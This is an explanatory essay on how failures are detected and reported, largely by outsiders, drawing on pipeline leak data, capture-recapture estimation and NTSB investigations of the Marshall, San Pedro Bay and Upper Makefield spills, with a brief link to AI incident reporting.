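# Independent incident reporting and the discovery of failures by outsiders, from pipelines and aviation to AI development

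## How failures come to be noticed, and how detection is measured

Incident reporting means recording a hazardous system's failures and *near misses* (events that could have caused harm but did not) so that operators and regulators can prevent future failures. Airlines, hospitals, railways and pipeline companies have done this for decades, and companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) have begun to. Most of the records come from the organisation that runs the system, which also owns most of the instruments that could detect a failure. Yet the first person to notice a failure is often a neighbour, a victim, an investigator or an outside researcher. How often this happens, and why, affects how far anyone can rely on a firm's reports about itself.

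On 14 August 2020, for example, two teenagers riding all-terrain vehicles near Huntersville, North Carolina, saw gasoline bubbling out of the ground beside a Colonial Pipeline line. The company shut the line down that day. According to WFAE's *Colonial Pipeline Reports Huntersville Leak Occurred At Site Of Previous Repair* (2020), Colonial's control system had registered no drop in pressure. Almost two years later, in *Huntersville*, a letter to the state regulator, Colonial's environmental director, McEwen (2022), dated the start of the leak to 27 July and put the loss at about 2 million gallons.

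Colonial is the *operator* here, the organisation that runs the system and is responsible for its safety. An airline, a hospital or an AI developer has the same role. *Operator monitoring* covers the sensors, software, logs, staff and internal reports that an operator uses to try to notice its own failures. A *third-party discovery* occurs when someone outside the operator notices a failure first. The *discovery source* is the person, instrument or body that noticed first. Records sometimes differ on the source. North Carolina DEQ's *Colonial Pipeline Spill*, a page from the state's environment department, attributes the detection to reports of gasoline odours and does not mention the teenagers, but in both accounts the first sign came from outside the company.

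An *AI agent* is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a command line. A *test environment* is a computer system in which a developer trains or evaluates a model and which the developer intends to isolate from the outside world. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines AI incident reporting to include potentially harmful failures during development as well as after release. An agent's misbehavior in a test environment can therefore count as an incident before any customer has used the model.

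### From the start of a failure to its publication

A failure that comes to light passes through five points:

start → signal → recognition → notification → publication

A failure starts and produces a signal, such as a meter reading, a smell, a log entry or a complaint. The operator recognises that the signal means a failure and notifies the authorities and the people affected, and eventually the public learns of it. The *detection lag* runs from the start of the failure to the operator's recognition of it. The *disclosure lag* runs from recognition to notification or, for the public, to publication. At Huntersville the detection lag was 18 days. The authorities knew of the leak on the same day as Colonial because first responders were at the site, but they received the 2-million-gallon figure only in July 2022, after earlier estimates made with a different method.

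Detection lags vary widely with the kind of failure. Accounting Today's *Organizations lose 5% to fraud each year*, which covers a study by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, reports that a workplace fraud typically lasts 12 months before anyone detects it. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds in that study, and over half of the tips came from employees. Figures for detection lag have two weaknesses. Someone, often the operator using its own data, has to reconstruct the start date afterwards. They also leave out failures that nobody has noticed yet, including some frauds that have run for years.

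### Four ways in which monitoring fails

Operator monitoring can fail at several points along this chain. The simplest case is a failure whose signal stays below the *detection threshold*, the smallest deviation that triggers an alarm. E&E News' *Giant N.C. spill shows gaps in pipeline safety* reported that Colonial's equipment could detect leaks as small as 3% of flow, which is 1.8 million gallons a day on a line that large. McEwen's letter puts the shortfall during the leak at roughly 0.13% of volume. The leak took 18 days to release what a leak at the threshold would have released in little more than a day. Operators can lower the threshold, but readings fluctuate during normal operation, so a more sensitive alarm also produces more false alarms.

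Detection can also fail when staff see a signal and explain it away. A controller might attribute an odd reading to a faulty sensor or a pump that has just started. These explanations are usually correct, so people keep accepting them.

Operators also record data that nobody analyses. Colonial kept a daily "Over/Short" figure for the line, the volume delivered minus the volume taken in. Its analysts later reviewed the figures for 2015 to 2022 and found a pattern that repeated from year to year, and a departure from it that began on 27 July 2020. The company's records therefore contained evidence of the leak from the first day, but even a diligent analyst might not have raised the alarm the next day, because the figure moves between positive and negative in ordinary operation. Colonial's reconstruction also compared the period of the leak with the weeks before and after it, and the later figures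 were not available at the time.

Finally, someone inside an organisation may recognise a failure, but the knowledge may go no further. An investigation in the Canadian forces found that supervisors had neither registered nor acted on four legitimate hazard reports from a corporal, and that two of the supervisors had torn up two of the reports. The unit's safety officer never heard about the hazards.

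Different breakdowns need different remedies. An *independent reporting channel* lets staff or outsiders report a failure to a body that neither runs the system nor answers to its operator. Such a channel would have helped the corporal, and it may also help where a signal was explained away over the objections of someone present. It could not have helped Colonial before 14 August, because no one had anything to report. Detecting that leak earlier would have required finer instruments, a closer reading of the meters, or people near enough to smell it.

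### First finders and capture rates

The share of a company's known failures that outsiders notice first depends on how quickly outsiders find them, as well as on how good the company's monitoring is. A share of 70% therefore does not mean that the monitoring misses 70% of failures. Suppose a monitor catches every pipeline leak in a suburb within a day, but neighbours always call first, within an hour. Outsiders then make 100% of first discoveries, although the monitor misses nothing. Along a pipeline through empty desert, the operator may be the discovery source for every leak on record because nobody else was there to find one, even if its monitoring overlooks most leaks.

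Computer break-ins show how much the share of failures that organizations detect themselves depends on who else might reveal them first. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) draws on intrusions that its subsidiary Mandiant investigated during 2025. Victims first detected 52% of them internally, outside parties notified the victim in 34%, and the attackers themselves did so in 14%. In ransomware cases, where criminals lock up a victim's files and demand payment, the attackers' share was 44% and the victims' own was 41%. Ransomware gangs have to announce themselves to be paid, so the lower internal share does not necessarily mean that these victims had worse monitoring.

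In the same investigations, organisations detected 52% of cases themselves in 2025, up from 43% in 2024. Google Cloud presents this as an improvement in organisations' view of their own systems. But the median time that an intruder went undetected also rose, from 11 days to 14. For espionage and for North Korean workers hired under false pretences, the median was 122 days. Either trend could reflect a change in the mix of attackers as easily as a change in defences.

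A monitor's *capture rate*, the share of all failures that it recorded, measures how well it detects them. The rate is hard to calculate because the total number of failures is unknown. Failures that nobody noticed are in no record, so sorting the known cases by discovery source can't reveal how many there were. Where auditors can examine a random sample of everything that happened, as they can with hospital charts, they can measure the rate more or less directly. Elsewhere, it has to be estimated.

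### The two-list estimate

The usual estimate is *capture-recapture*, which biologists use for counting animals. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back; if half of the next catch carries a mark, the first catch was about half of the fish in the lake. Two lists of failures can play the part of the two catches. Write *n₁* for the number on the operator's list, *n₂* for the number on a list that outsiders made, and *m* for the number on both. The estimated total is

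N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose the operator lists 60 failures, outsiders list 40, and 20 are on both lists. The operator caught 20 of the outsiders' 40, or half. If it also caught half of all other failures, then its 60 are half of the total, and the total number of failures, N, is 60 × 40 / 20 = 120. The operator's capture rate is about 50% and the outsiders' about 33%. The two lists together contain 80 different failures (60 + 40 − 20), which leaves about 40 on neither.

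First-finder shares are only loosely related to capture rates. With the same numbers, if outsiders were quicker on all 20 of the shared failures, they were first on 40 of the 80 known ones, or 50%. If the operator was quicker on all 20, the outsiders' share is 25%. The operator's capture rate is 50% in both cases.

*Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* applies this formula to death records and sets out four conditions for it. Both lists must cover the same closed population, which for failures means the same system over the same months. Whoever compares the lists must match entries correctly. If clerks miss 5 of the 20 matches because the two lists describe those failures differently, m falls to 15 and N rises to 160. Every failure must have the same chance of getting onto a list. The lists must also be independent, so that a failure's presence on one doesn't change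 its chance of being on the other.

Real failures rarely meet the last two conditions. Large failures are easier for everyone to see, which can make the estimate too low. Suppose there were 280 failures, 40 large and 240 small. The operator catches 30 of the large ones and 30 of the small ones, outsiders catch 24 and 16, and the lists share 18 and 2. The totals are again 60, 40 and 20, so the formula again gives 120, less than half the true number. The estimate can also be too high if each side tends to see failures that the other misses. Suppose there were 100 failures, 64 inside the plant, where the operator has sensors, and 36 beyond the fence, where the neighbours are. The operator catches 48 of those inside and 12 of those outside, outsiders catch 16 and 24, and the lists share 12 and 8. The totals are the same, so the formula still gives 120, which is 20 more than the true number.

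| Failures that really occurred | Operator's list | Outsiders' list | On both | Estimate N | Operator's real capture rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120, all equally visible | 60 | 40 | 20 | 120 | 50% |
| 280: 40 large + 240 small | 30 + 30 = 60 | 24 + 16 = 40 | 18 + 2 = 20 | 120 | 21% |
| 100: 64 inside + 36 outside | 48 + 12 = 60 | 16 + 24 = 40 | 12 + 8 = 20 | 120 | 60% |

The three counts alone cannot distinguish these situations. *Generating contingency tables with fixed marginal probabilities and dependence structures* (2023) says that independence cannot be verified with this kind of data, and recommends dividing the population into groups and assuming independence only within each. In the example, this gives 30 × 24 / 18 = 40 large failures and 30 × 16 / 2 = 240 small ones, which add up to the true total of 280. The method works here because the example has only one hidden difference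 and the analyst knows what it is. Adding another source can also help. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, a review of disease registers, recommends using at least three, because an analyst needs an extra list to test whether the others depend on each other. Neither remedy can recover a class of failure that never appears on any list.

Dependence also arises when the people compiling the lists talk to each other. *On the Estimation of Homogeneous Population Size in a Complex Dual-record System* (2014) distinguishes this from dependence in the events themselves. It is a serious problem for incident records. If the outsiders in the first example telephone the operator about each of their 40 failures, and the operator logs every call, the operator's list grows to 80. All 40 of the outsiders' entries are now on both lists, so N = 80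 × 40 / 40 = 80, and the operator appears to have caught every failure. An operator's list is therefore useful for this estimate only if it shows which failures the operator found itself.

American statistics on killings by police show how the method works under imperfect conditions. *Assessment of Coverage in the Arrest-Related Deaths Program* (Banks, Couzens and Planty 2015) compared two federal lists, both of which relied on voluntary reports from law enforcement agencies. Over eight years, one list recorded 3,620 killings and the other 3,385, with 5,324 different cases between them. The estimated total was 7,427, which means each list captured a little under half of the deaths and 28% were on neither. The lists were not independent, because some state coordinators used the same reporting mechanism for both, and the analysts adjusted for this. The estimate of 7,427 assumes that agencies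 which reported to neither list had no such deaths. A higher estimate, 9,937, assumes that those agencies resembled the ones that did report, and it lowers the first list's capture rate from 49% to 36%.

Banks and colleagues began their assessment partly because the number of killings the program recorded had jumped. Up to 2008, it had recorded an average of 406 a year. Program staff then began searching for cases themselves through web searches and news alerts, and sent what they found to the state coordinators for checking. The count rose to 496 in 2009 and 689 in 2011, when the program captured an estimated 69% of the total.

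## Who finds pipeline leaks in the United States

Pipeline operators in the United States report accidents to a federal regulator, the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA). In January 2010, PHMSA introduced a more detailed report form, on which the operator selects who first identified the release from a list that includes the control room, company patrols, emergency services and members of the public. Engineers at the consultancy Kiefner and Associates tallied these answers for PHMSA. Their *Leak Detection Study* (Shaw, Phillips and colleagues, 2012) found that control rooms were the first to identify about one in six releases along long-distance pipelines.

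### How operators watch a line

Sensors along a pipeline send pressure and flow readings to a control room, where controllers start and stop pumps and open and close valves. The industry calls this system SCADA, for supervisory control and data acquisition. Its main purpose is operating the line, but a controller may also notice a leak as an unexplained fall in pressure. According to Shaw and colleagues, simple monitoring of pressure and flow catches large ruptures at best. A leak close to the inlet or outlet of a line barely changes the pressure. Gas is harder to monitor than oil because it compresses easily, and only a fairly large loss produces a measurable drop at a distant sensor.

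*Computational pipeline monitoring* (CPM) is software that looks for smaller losses, usually with data from the same instruments. In its basic form it works like a bank reconciliation:

imbalance = volume in − volume out − increase in the volume stored in the pipe

The last term is needed because the amount of liquid in a long pipe changes with pressure and temperature. The software estimates this amount and raises an alarm if the imbalance exceeds a set threshold. More elaborate programs simulate the flow in detail and can detect a leak of a given size sooner.

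Operators also send out aircraft and ground crews to look for signs of leaks, and federal rules require such surveys on liquid lines. Tools that travel through the pipe can find leaks as small as a pinhole, but only as they pass. Cables and chemical sensors outside the pipe can be more sensitive than any method that relies on pressure and flow. But they're expensive to add to an existing line, and the oil pipeline industry doubts their reliability over long distances.

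Most operators rely on SCADA and CPM because the meters are already there and the software costs relatively little to add. Shaw and colleagues recommend using at least two methods that depend on different physical principles. Two programs that read the same meters can both miss a leak for the same reason, just as two lists of failures can omit the same ones.

### What a threshold lets through

Suppose a line carries 10,000 barrels an hour and the CPM threshold is 1% of flow. If the readings were perfectly steady, a leak of up to 100 barrels (4,200 gallons) an hour could continue without an alarm, releasing about 100,000 gallons in a day. On a line that carries 1,000 barrels an hour, the limit would be 10 barrels an hour. Uncertainty in the meters and in the pipe's contents grows with the flow, so larger leaks can go undetected on busier lines.

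Lowering the threshold would detect smaller leaks but cause more false alarms, because readings fluctuate even on a sound line. Suppose the hourly imbalance on such a line follows a bell curve around zero, with a standard deviation of a third of 1% of flow, or about 33 barrels. The 1% threshold is then three standard deviations from zero, and chance alone would push the reading past it in about one hour in 740, causing about 12 false alarms a year. At a threshold of 0.5%, chance would do so in about one hour in 15, causing about 585 false alarms a year, roughly fifty times as many.

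An operator can also average the readings over a longer period, so that random errors partly cancel out. If the hourly errors in the example are independent, the standard deviation of a 24-hour average is only about 7 barrels an hour, and a threshold three standard deviations from zero falls from 100 barrels an hour to about 20. But the operator has to wait a day for that average, and in that time a leak of 20 barrels an hour releases about 20,000 gallons.

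Averaging doesn't remove a constant error. If the inlet meter always reads 0.25% too high, the software calculates a false loss of 25 barrels an hour, which is enough to keep the more sensitive alarm on. PHMSA's *Summary of Comments to Leak Detection Draft Report and Contractor Responses* shows that the industry and Kiefner's engineers disagreed on many points, including the accuracy of meters. The engineers had written that meters reliably accurate to better than about 1% were hard to find. The American Petroleum Institute (API) and the Association of Oil Pipe Lines (AOPL) replied that most meters used when oil changes owner are accurate to within 0.25%. They also pointed out that a statistical method needs repeatable readings more than accurate ones, because it can compare a line's readings with earlier readings from the same line. Colonial's analysts made such a comparison after the Huntersville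 leak.

API and AOPL warned that too many false alarms can lead controllers to assume that the next alarm is false too. Shaw and colleagues described some operators whose systems instead raise so few alarms of any kind that they flag only large ruptures, but told API and AOPL that they meant this as an extreme case.

### Who noticed first, 2010 to 2012

The Kiefner count covers reports from 1 January 2010 to 7 July 2012. For liquid and gas transmission lines, it includes only releases on the *right-of-way*, the strip of land along the route, not those at pump stations and other company sites. Hazardous liquids are mainly crude oil, fuels such as gasoline, and liquefied gases such as propane. Gas transmission lines carry gas over long distances, and distribution networks bring it to customers. The "larger" releases in the table below came from the pipe itself and exceeded the average volume,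 which was 29,230 gallons for liquid and about 30 million cubic feet for gas.

| First to identify the release | Hazardous liquids, all | Hazardous liquids, larger | Gas transmission, all | Gas transmission, larger | Gas distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control room (controller, SCADA or CPM) | 33 (17%) | 13 (46%) | 22 (16%) | 10 (45%) | 1 (under 1%) |
| Patrols and other company staff or contractors | 52 (26%) | 7 (25%) | 52 (37%) | 4 (18%) | 54 (20%) |
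| Emergency responders | 14 (7%) | 5 (18%) | 4 (3%) | 1 (5%) | 157 (57%) |
| Members of the public | 45 (23%) | 3 (11%) | 38 (27%) | 5 (23%) | 19 (7%) |
| Third party that caused the damage | 11 (6%) | 0 | 15 (11%) | 1 (5%) | 32 (12%) |
| Pressure test or other | 10 (5%) | 0 | 10 (7%) | 1 (5%) | 13 (5%) |
| No answer | 32 (16%) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 197 | 28 | 141 | 22 | 276 |

Outsiders were first to identify 36% of the releases from liquid lines, 40% of those from gas transmission lines and 75% of those from gas distribution networks. These shares combine emergency responders, the public and third parties such as excavation crews that had hit the pipe. On liquid lines, the company's patrols, local workers and contractors found more releases than its control room did. A discovery in the field can still delay the response, because someone has to tell the control room staff before they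 can stop the pumps.

Control rooms did much better with larger spills. They were first to identify 13 of the 28 larger liquid releases, but only 20 of the other 169. The 28 larger releases spilled about 3.45 million gallons, or 69% of the total for all 197. The median release from the pipe itself was only 1,004 gallons, which a mass balance on a busy line could hardly detect.

Even for the larger spills, though, the control room was often not the first to discover the spill, despite having a working SCADA system. Operators reported that SCADA was functional in all 28 cases and helped detect 19 of them. CPM was functional in 16 and helped in 7. Since the control room was first in only 13 cases, SCADA must have helped detect at least 6 spills that someone else had already identified. The share of spills found first by the control room therefore understates the share that SCADA eventually helped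 detect.

In gas distribution, the share of under 1% mostly reflects a lack of SCADA systems and control rooms. The American Public Gas Association, which represents publicly owned gas utilities, told PHMSA that over 90% of distribution operators probably had neither. The reporting rules also affect the figures. A gas company has to report a release if it kills someone or puts someone in hospital, causes at least $50,000 in damage or loses 3 million cubic feet of gas. Fire crews are likely to come to releases that meet either of the first two conditions, and somebody usually has to call them. Some of the 157 discoveries credited to emergency responders may therefore have started with a neighbour who smelled gas.

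The form's data also cannot show how long a release went undetected, although they can show who noticed it. Operators give the time when they identified the release, which can be long after it began, and they do not have to state when the control room learned of it.

### The industry's objections

In October 2012, the oil pipeline associations API and AOPL criticized the draft of the study. In *Comments on PHMSA's Draft Leak Detection Study*, Lidiak and Black (2012) wrote on their behalf that Kiefner had based its view of the industry on interviews with nine liquid pipeline operators, five gas transmission operators and five gas distribution companies. About 350 liquid operators were registered with PHMSA. The criticism is fair when applied to the study's account of company practice. For instance, none of the nine liquid operators told the interviewers that they installed extra or better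 meters solely to detect leaks. API and AOPL replied that several operators did so, including some of those interviewed, and the engineers agreed that many others did. The small number of interviews does not affect the discovery figures, which came from accident reports.

Lidiak and Black also objected to how the draft handled missing answers. Operators can file a short form for a liquid spill of less than five barrels if it had no serious consequences, and this form has no questions about SCADA or CPM. The draft had treated the blanks as a poor response rate. Kiefner's engineers replied that separating out the small spills would have a negligible effect on the results. Leaving out the 32 blanks raises the control room's share from 17% to 20% and the outsiders' share from 36% to 42%, so the correction doesn't make the operators' monitoring look much better.

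API and AOPL made a more substantial complaint, that the draft did not discuss how detection differed by spill size. SCADA and CPM were the first source for 12% of all the liquid releases and 39% of the larger ones (the control room figures in the table also include discoveries credited to the controller). The associations considered this contrast key to reasonable expectations of the technology. The engineers replied that readers could find it in the data, and added some explanation to the final report. The associations were right about its importance, because a single figure of 17% combines ruptures that controllers should notice with seeps that their instruments cannot register.

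Total volume does not cleanly separate sudden releases from slow leaks, because a spill can be large if the pipe burst or if a small leak continued for weeks. Operators classified seven of the 28 larger liquid spills as leaks, six as ruptures and ten as punctures. If some of those leaks were long-running, the control room may have found more than 46% of the sudden releases. The rate at which oil escaped would be a better test of the instruments than the total volume.

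Richard Kuprewicz, president of Accufacts, a consultancy that investigates pipeline failures, made a related request for a table that separated ruptures from leaks (Accufacts, 2012). Kiefner's engineers declined because operators decide for themselves which label to use, and the engineers could not check whether each label was correct. Kuprewicz still strongly supported the study, which he saw as evidence that remote detection was very unreliable and could be improved considerably on both liquid and gas lines. His claim that SCADA and CPM had detected "much less than 20%" of large releases doesn't fit the final figures, in which those systems were first to identify 39% of the larger liquid spills and 45% of the larger gas transmission releases.

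INGAA, the gas transmission companies' association, disputed what should count as monitoring. It complained that the engineers had concentrated on SCADA and CPM although they had data on patrols, local staff and the public. It regarded all of these as detection sources that an operator could coordinate to respond faster. The engineers answered that controllers are responsible for watching the line, while patrols work part-time and the public finds leaks more or less by chance. They did not accept the public as a means of leak detection. PHMSA's summary of the exchange shows that the two sides agreed on who had found the leaks. INGAA's position has some practical merit, since the public was first to identify 38 of the 141 gas transmission releases, but an operator cannot control when members of the public will be near a pipeline.

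API and AOPL also asked why CPM had failed to identify so many releases first. They argued that nobody could recommend additional systems without understanding the shortcomings of the existing ones. The engineers replied that they didn't understand the remark and changed nothing. This leaves a gap in the study, because a count of discovery sources doesn't show whether a leak was below the detection threshold or triggered an alarm that a controller dismissed.

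The same gap made the benefits of better detection hard to estimate. The draft assumed that a leak detection system would reduce the cost of a spill by 75%. One industry reviewer thought this might be ten times too high. API and AOPL noted that control rooms were already the first to identify 46% of the larger spills, and that much of the oil drains out of a pipe after detection. Kiefner's engineers defended the figure by suggesting that, on average, at least 75% of a spill occurs before the operator knows about it. If so, earlier detection could prevent a great deal of damage, but the study's data cannot confirm the suggestion because the accident form does not record when a release began.

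### Rules on leak detection and a penalty in 2026

Federal rules require operators that use CPM on liquid pipelines to follow an API standard for operating, maintaining and testing the system, keeping records and training staff. This work includes keeping alarm thresholds suited to the line. Shaw and colleagues noted that the Canadian standard goes further, with measurable performance requirements for leak detection. They also found that CPM's performance depends unpredictably on how engineers configure the software, so two companies can get very different results from the same program.

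PHMSA can fine an operator that breaks these rules. In January 2026 it opened a case against Collins Pipeline Company that it linked to an accident in St. Bernard Parish, Louisiana, on 27 December 2021. PHMSA's *Enforcement Action Details* (2026) lists four alleged violations. One concerned the rule on computational leak detection, two concerned the rules for managing the integrity of pipelines where a spill would do the most harm, and one concerned the company's procedures manual. PHMSA issued its final order on 20 March 2026, more than four years after the accident, and collected the full proposed penalty of $195,700. The U.S. Department of Transportation has also announced alleged violations of leak detection requirements by another operator, Panther, but in a notice of probable violation rather than a final order.

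## Pipeline accidents in which warnings were explained away

PHMSA's accident form records who first identified a spill but not whether an alarm had already sounded in the control room. Accident investigators can find this out from alarm logs, recorded calls and interviews. In the spills at Marshall, Michigan, and off Huntington Beach, California, they found that controllers had received repeated leak alarms and attributed them to something else. A third leak, at Upper Makefield, Pennsylvania, was probably too slow to trigger any alarm, and residents first noticed it when their water smelled of petroleum.

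### Marshall, Michigan, July 2010

Enbridge's Line 6B carried crude oil from Griffith, Indiana, to Sarnia, Ontario. Controllers in Edmonton, Alberta, ran it remotely. On 25 July 2010 the pipe ruptured in a wetland at Marshall, Michigan. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the next 17 hours almost minute by minute in *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012).

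The pipe split at 5:58 p.m., as a controller was completing a planned shutdown that was to last ten hours. The Marshall pump station stopped automatically, and three alarms appeared on the controller's screen almost at once. By 6:03 p.m. the leak-detection software had raised its most severe alarm, which indicated a large difference between the amounts of oil entering and leaving the line. An analyst who assessed such alarms for the control room attributed it to *column separation*.

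Column separation is a gap that forms in the liquid when the pressure in a pipe falls low enough for some of the oil to turn to vapor. Newly pumped oil then fills the gap instead of coming out at the far end, and the pressure beyond the gap stays low. A rupture produces much the same readings. Continued pumping eventually fills a gap, but it pushes more oil out of a rupture. Column separation is most common at high points along a route, and the land around Marshall was nearly flat.

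The leak alarm cleared within minutes, and the controllers stopped worrying about the low pressure at Marshall. But the alarm would have cleared after any shutdown, because the oil stops flowing. A new shift took over at about 8 p.m., and one of its two shift leads later told investigators that nobody had mentioned the alarm to him.

The new shift started the line at 4:04 a.m. The leak alarm returned eight minutes later, and a second analyst again diagnosed column separation. Company rules required controllers to stop the line if they couldn't restore the column within ten minutes. A shift lead instead used a draft procedure that allowed extra time to fill a drained line, and estimated that filling it would take about 20 minutes. The line ran for almost an hour, during which the controller told a colleague at the Sarnia terminal that it must have drained, "or else I'm leaking. One of the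 two." By 5:00 a.m. he was pumping about 396,000 gallons an hour, but Sarnia had received only 71,062 gallons since the start. Another company procedure required controllers to treat a leak as confirmed if the volumes pumped and received differed by more than 10%. The controllers shut the line down at 5:03 a.m. but did not declare a leak.

At 6:35 a.m. a shift lead phoned the on-call supervisor. The analyst described the alarm as false, and the supervisor approved a second start. It lasted from 7:20 to 7:52 a.m. and set off many more leak alarms, while the pressure downstream of Marshall never rose above 4 pounds per square inch. The terminal controller at Sarnia told investigators that he had raised the possibility of a leak that morning and that the analyst had dismissed it.

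A controller on the third shift found the previous evening's sharp pressure drop in the records and told his shift lead. At 10:16 a.m. the other shift lead asked Enbridge's regional manager in Chicago whether to send someone to walk the line. The manager didn't think so. "We haven't had any phone calls," he said, adding that in such good weather somebody would see or smell a rupture. He also agreed to a third start of the pipeline.

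Before that could happen, an employee of Consumers Energy, a gas and electricity utility, called the control room's emergency number at 11:17 a.m. to report that oil was getting into a creek. The call came 17 hours and 19 minutes after the rupture, and controllers began closing valves a minute later. At 11:41 a.m. an employee from Enbridge's maintenance shop in Marshall confirmed that there was oil on the ground.

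The line lost about 843,444 gallons. The NTSB calculated that controllers had pumped 81% of this, or 683,436 gallons, into the broken pipe during the two restarts. Without the restarts, the spill would have been about 160,000 gallons. By July 2012 the cleanup had cost more than $767 million.

The board concluded that the control room staff had worked badly as a team. The analysts were supposed to judge whether the software was working properly, but on the second shift the analyst also proposed a cause and a remedy, and more senior people deferred to him. Enbridge had never trained analysts, controllers and shift leads together. Staff had also become used to exceeding the ten-minute limit, which had been in the company's manual for 19 years. Enbridge had adopted it after a rupture at Grand Rapids, Minnesota, in 1991. Its controllers had also blamed column separation and faulty instruments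 then, and had pumped oil into the broken line for more than an hour.

An earlier warning had concerned the pipe itself. In 2005 an inspection tool detected the 51.6-inch defect that later ruptured. A junior analyst at the inspection contractor classed it as a field of small cracks, but a supervisor changed the label to a single crack-like feature, which Enbridge assessed by a different test. The NTSB found that Enbridge would probably have dug up the pipe under the first label. According to the Center for Public Integrity, the NTSB's chairman, Deborah Hersman, also blamed the regulator and compared leaving companies too much authority over their own risks to a fox guarding a henhouse.

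### San Pedro Bay, California, October 2021

The San Pedro Bay Pipeline ran 17 miles from a group of oil platforms to Long Beach. Its operator, Beta Offshore, controlled it from one of the platforms, Elly. During a storm in January 2021, two container ships dragged their anchors across the pipe and pushed it as much as 105 feet out of place. Neither the ships' crews nor the service that directs ship traffic in the bay told Beta. Cracks grew in the damaged section for more than eight months before oil escaped.

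NTSB's *Anchor Strike of Underwater Pipeline and Eventual Crude Oil Release* (2024) lists eight leak alarms between the afternoon of 1 October and the next morning:

| Leak alarm | Pump stopped | Pump restarted | What the staff did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4:10 p.m. | 5:10 p.m. | 5:40 p.m. | Let the line settle |
| 5:52 p.m. | 5:53 p.m. | 7:03 p.m. | Looked for a leak on the platform |
| 7:15 p.m. | 7:42 p.m. | 8:29 p.m. | Rebooted the leak-detection system |
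| 8:39 p.m. | 8:43 p.m. | 9:12 p.m. | Switched to another flow meter |
| 9:23 p.m. | 9:24 p.m. | 9:44 p.m. | Found no fault in meters or valves |
| 10:01 p.m. | 10:33 p.m. | 11:15 p.m. | — |
| 11:30 p.m. | about 2:20 a.m. | 5:11 a.m. | Compared volumes by hand; sent a boat in the dark |
| 5:28 a.m. | 6:04 a.m. | — | Sent the boat again in daylight |

The controllers had several reasons to doubt the alarms. That afternoon, a fault in a tank on the platform had sent so much water into the line that its contents were about half water instead of the normal 0.5%. The communication link between the platform and the shore also kept failing, setting off six alarms in one two-hour period. The day controller told investigators that he had taken the first leak alarm for another loss of communication, because "it happens to us all the time." The software also placed the leak at mile 0, on the platform,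 where staff looked and found nothing. The leak was several miles away under the sea. Beta's own plan said that the software located small leaks less accurately than large ones.

But the alarm came back within 10 to 17 minutes of every restart. Random communication failures would be unlikely to produce such a regular pattern, although excess water or a faulty meter might. Most of the night's checks looked for faulty equipment or for oil escaping on the platform. A more informative check ran from about 12:20 to 2:20 a.m., when staff compared the meters at both ends of the pipeline by hand and found that 16 to 20 barrels an hour were going missing. A lost signal could not explain the difference, because staff took the readings on the spot.

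Beta then sent a contractor's boat along the route. The crew searched with a spotlight and flashlights, tried to smell oil, and reported at 5:10 a.m. that they had found none. The controller restarted the pump a minute later. On a second trip, at about 8:09 a.m., the crew saw a sheen a mile and a half long. This was 16 hours after the first alarm and two hours after the eighth and final shutdown.

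The pipe released an estimated 588 barrels, or about 24,700 gallons, and the spill caused about $160 million in damage. Beta's written procedure, in bold red letters, required controllers to shut down the line if the system indicated a leak, then isolate it by closing valves. The controllers stopped the pumps eight times but restarted them after seven of those stops. The NTSB blamed insufficient training for the 14-hour delay in stopping the pumps for good, and listed the excess water, the wrong leak location and the frequent communication alarms as contributing causes.

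Outsiders saw the oil long before Beta's contractor confirmed the spill, although that confirmation could make the accident count as the operator's own discovery. A ship's crew noticed a sheen at 6:13 p.m. on 1 October, shortly before sunset, and reported it to the Coast Guard and then to the National Response Center, the federal hotline for spills. The authorities decided they could not send anyone before morning, partly because their crews were supporting an air show. At 6:58 p.m. a satellite recorded a possible slick less than three miles from the pipeline, which the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported to the hotline at 1:57 a.m. Nobody told Beta about either report, and no rule required the hotline to do so. Beta's controllers received alarms all evening without knowing that anyone had seen oil, and the authorities did not know about the alarms.

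### Upper Makefield, Pennsylvania, 2023 to 2025

Sunoco's Twin Oaks pipeline carries gasoline, diesel and jet fuel 105 miles from Aston, Pennsylvania, to Newark, New Jersey. State Senator Steve Santarsiero's *Upper Makefield Sunoco Pipeline Leak Timeline* dates the first report of a petroleum smell in a resident's water to September 2023. More reports followed through 2024, but nobody attributed them to the pipeline at the time. Between 9 and 23 January 2025, the state's environment department inspected the wells and water at homes where residents had reported smells. On 31 January, Sunoco notified the National Response Center of a leak of 156 barrels of jet fuel.

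Pennsylvania's Department of Environmental Protection (DEP) says the leak contaminated seven wells in the Mt. Eyre Manor neighborhood. Contractors have since installed water treatment systems in 112 homes, including the seven with contaminated wells. If the smell in September 2023 came from this leak, the leak began at least 16 months before it was found, and earlier still if fuel took time to reach the first well.

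A flow-based system would have struggled to detect the leak because its average rate was so low. The 156 barrels leaked over about 490 to 520 days, from September 2023 to the end of January 2025, an average of roughly a third of a barrel, or 13 gallons, a day. On a line that carries 1,000 barrels an hour, a leak at a 1% threshold would release 156 barrels in less than 16 hours. Even a constant meter error of 0.25% would be 2.5 barrels an hour, almost 190 times the average leak rate.

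The leak's start date is uncertain, but this hardly affects the conclusion. According to the senator's timeline, the leak resulted from a May 2022 repair in which Energy Transfer, Sunoco's parent company, fitted a reinforcing sleeve around the pipe. If the leak began then, the average rate was about half as high. If all the fuel escaped during January 2025, the rate was 5 barrels a day, still about a fiftieth of the threshold in the example. Only a release concentrated into a few hours would have reached that threshold, which is unlikely given the earlier smells.

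PHMSA's *USDOT Issues Safety Order for Upper Makefield Township Pipeline Leak* (2025) confirms that the leak site had a sleeve of this kind, known as Type A. PHMSA proposed safety measures on 13 February 2025, and Sunoco agreed to a final set on 30 April. The resulting order, PHMSA (2025), requires Sunoco to keep the pressure along the whole line at least 20% below its earlier level until the agency approves an increase. Sunoco must also check every Type A sleeve and remove any whose soundness it cannot assure. The agreement contains no finding that the company broke the law.

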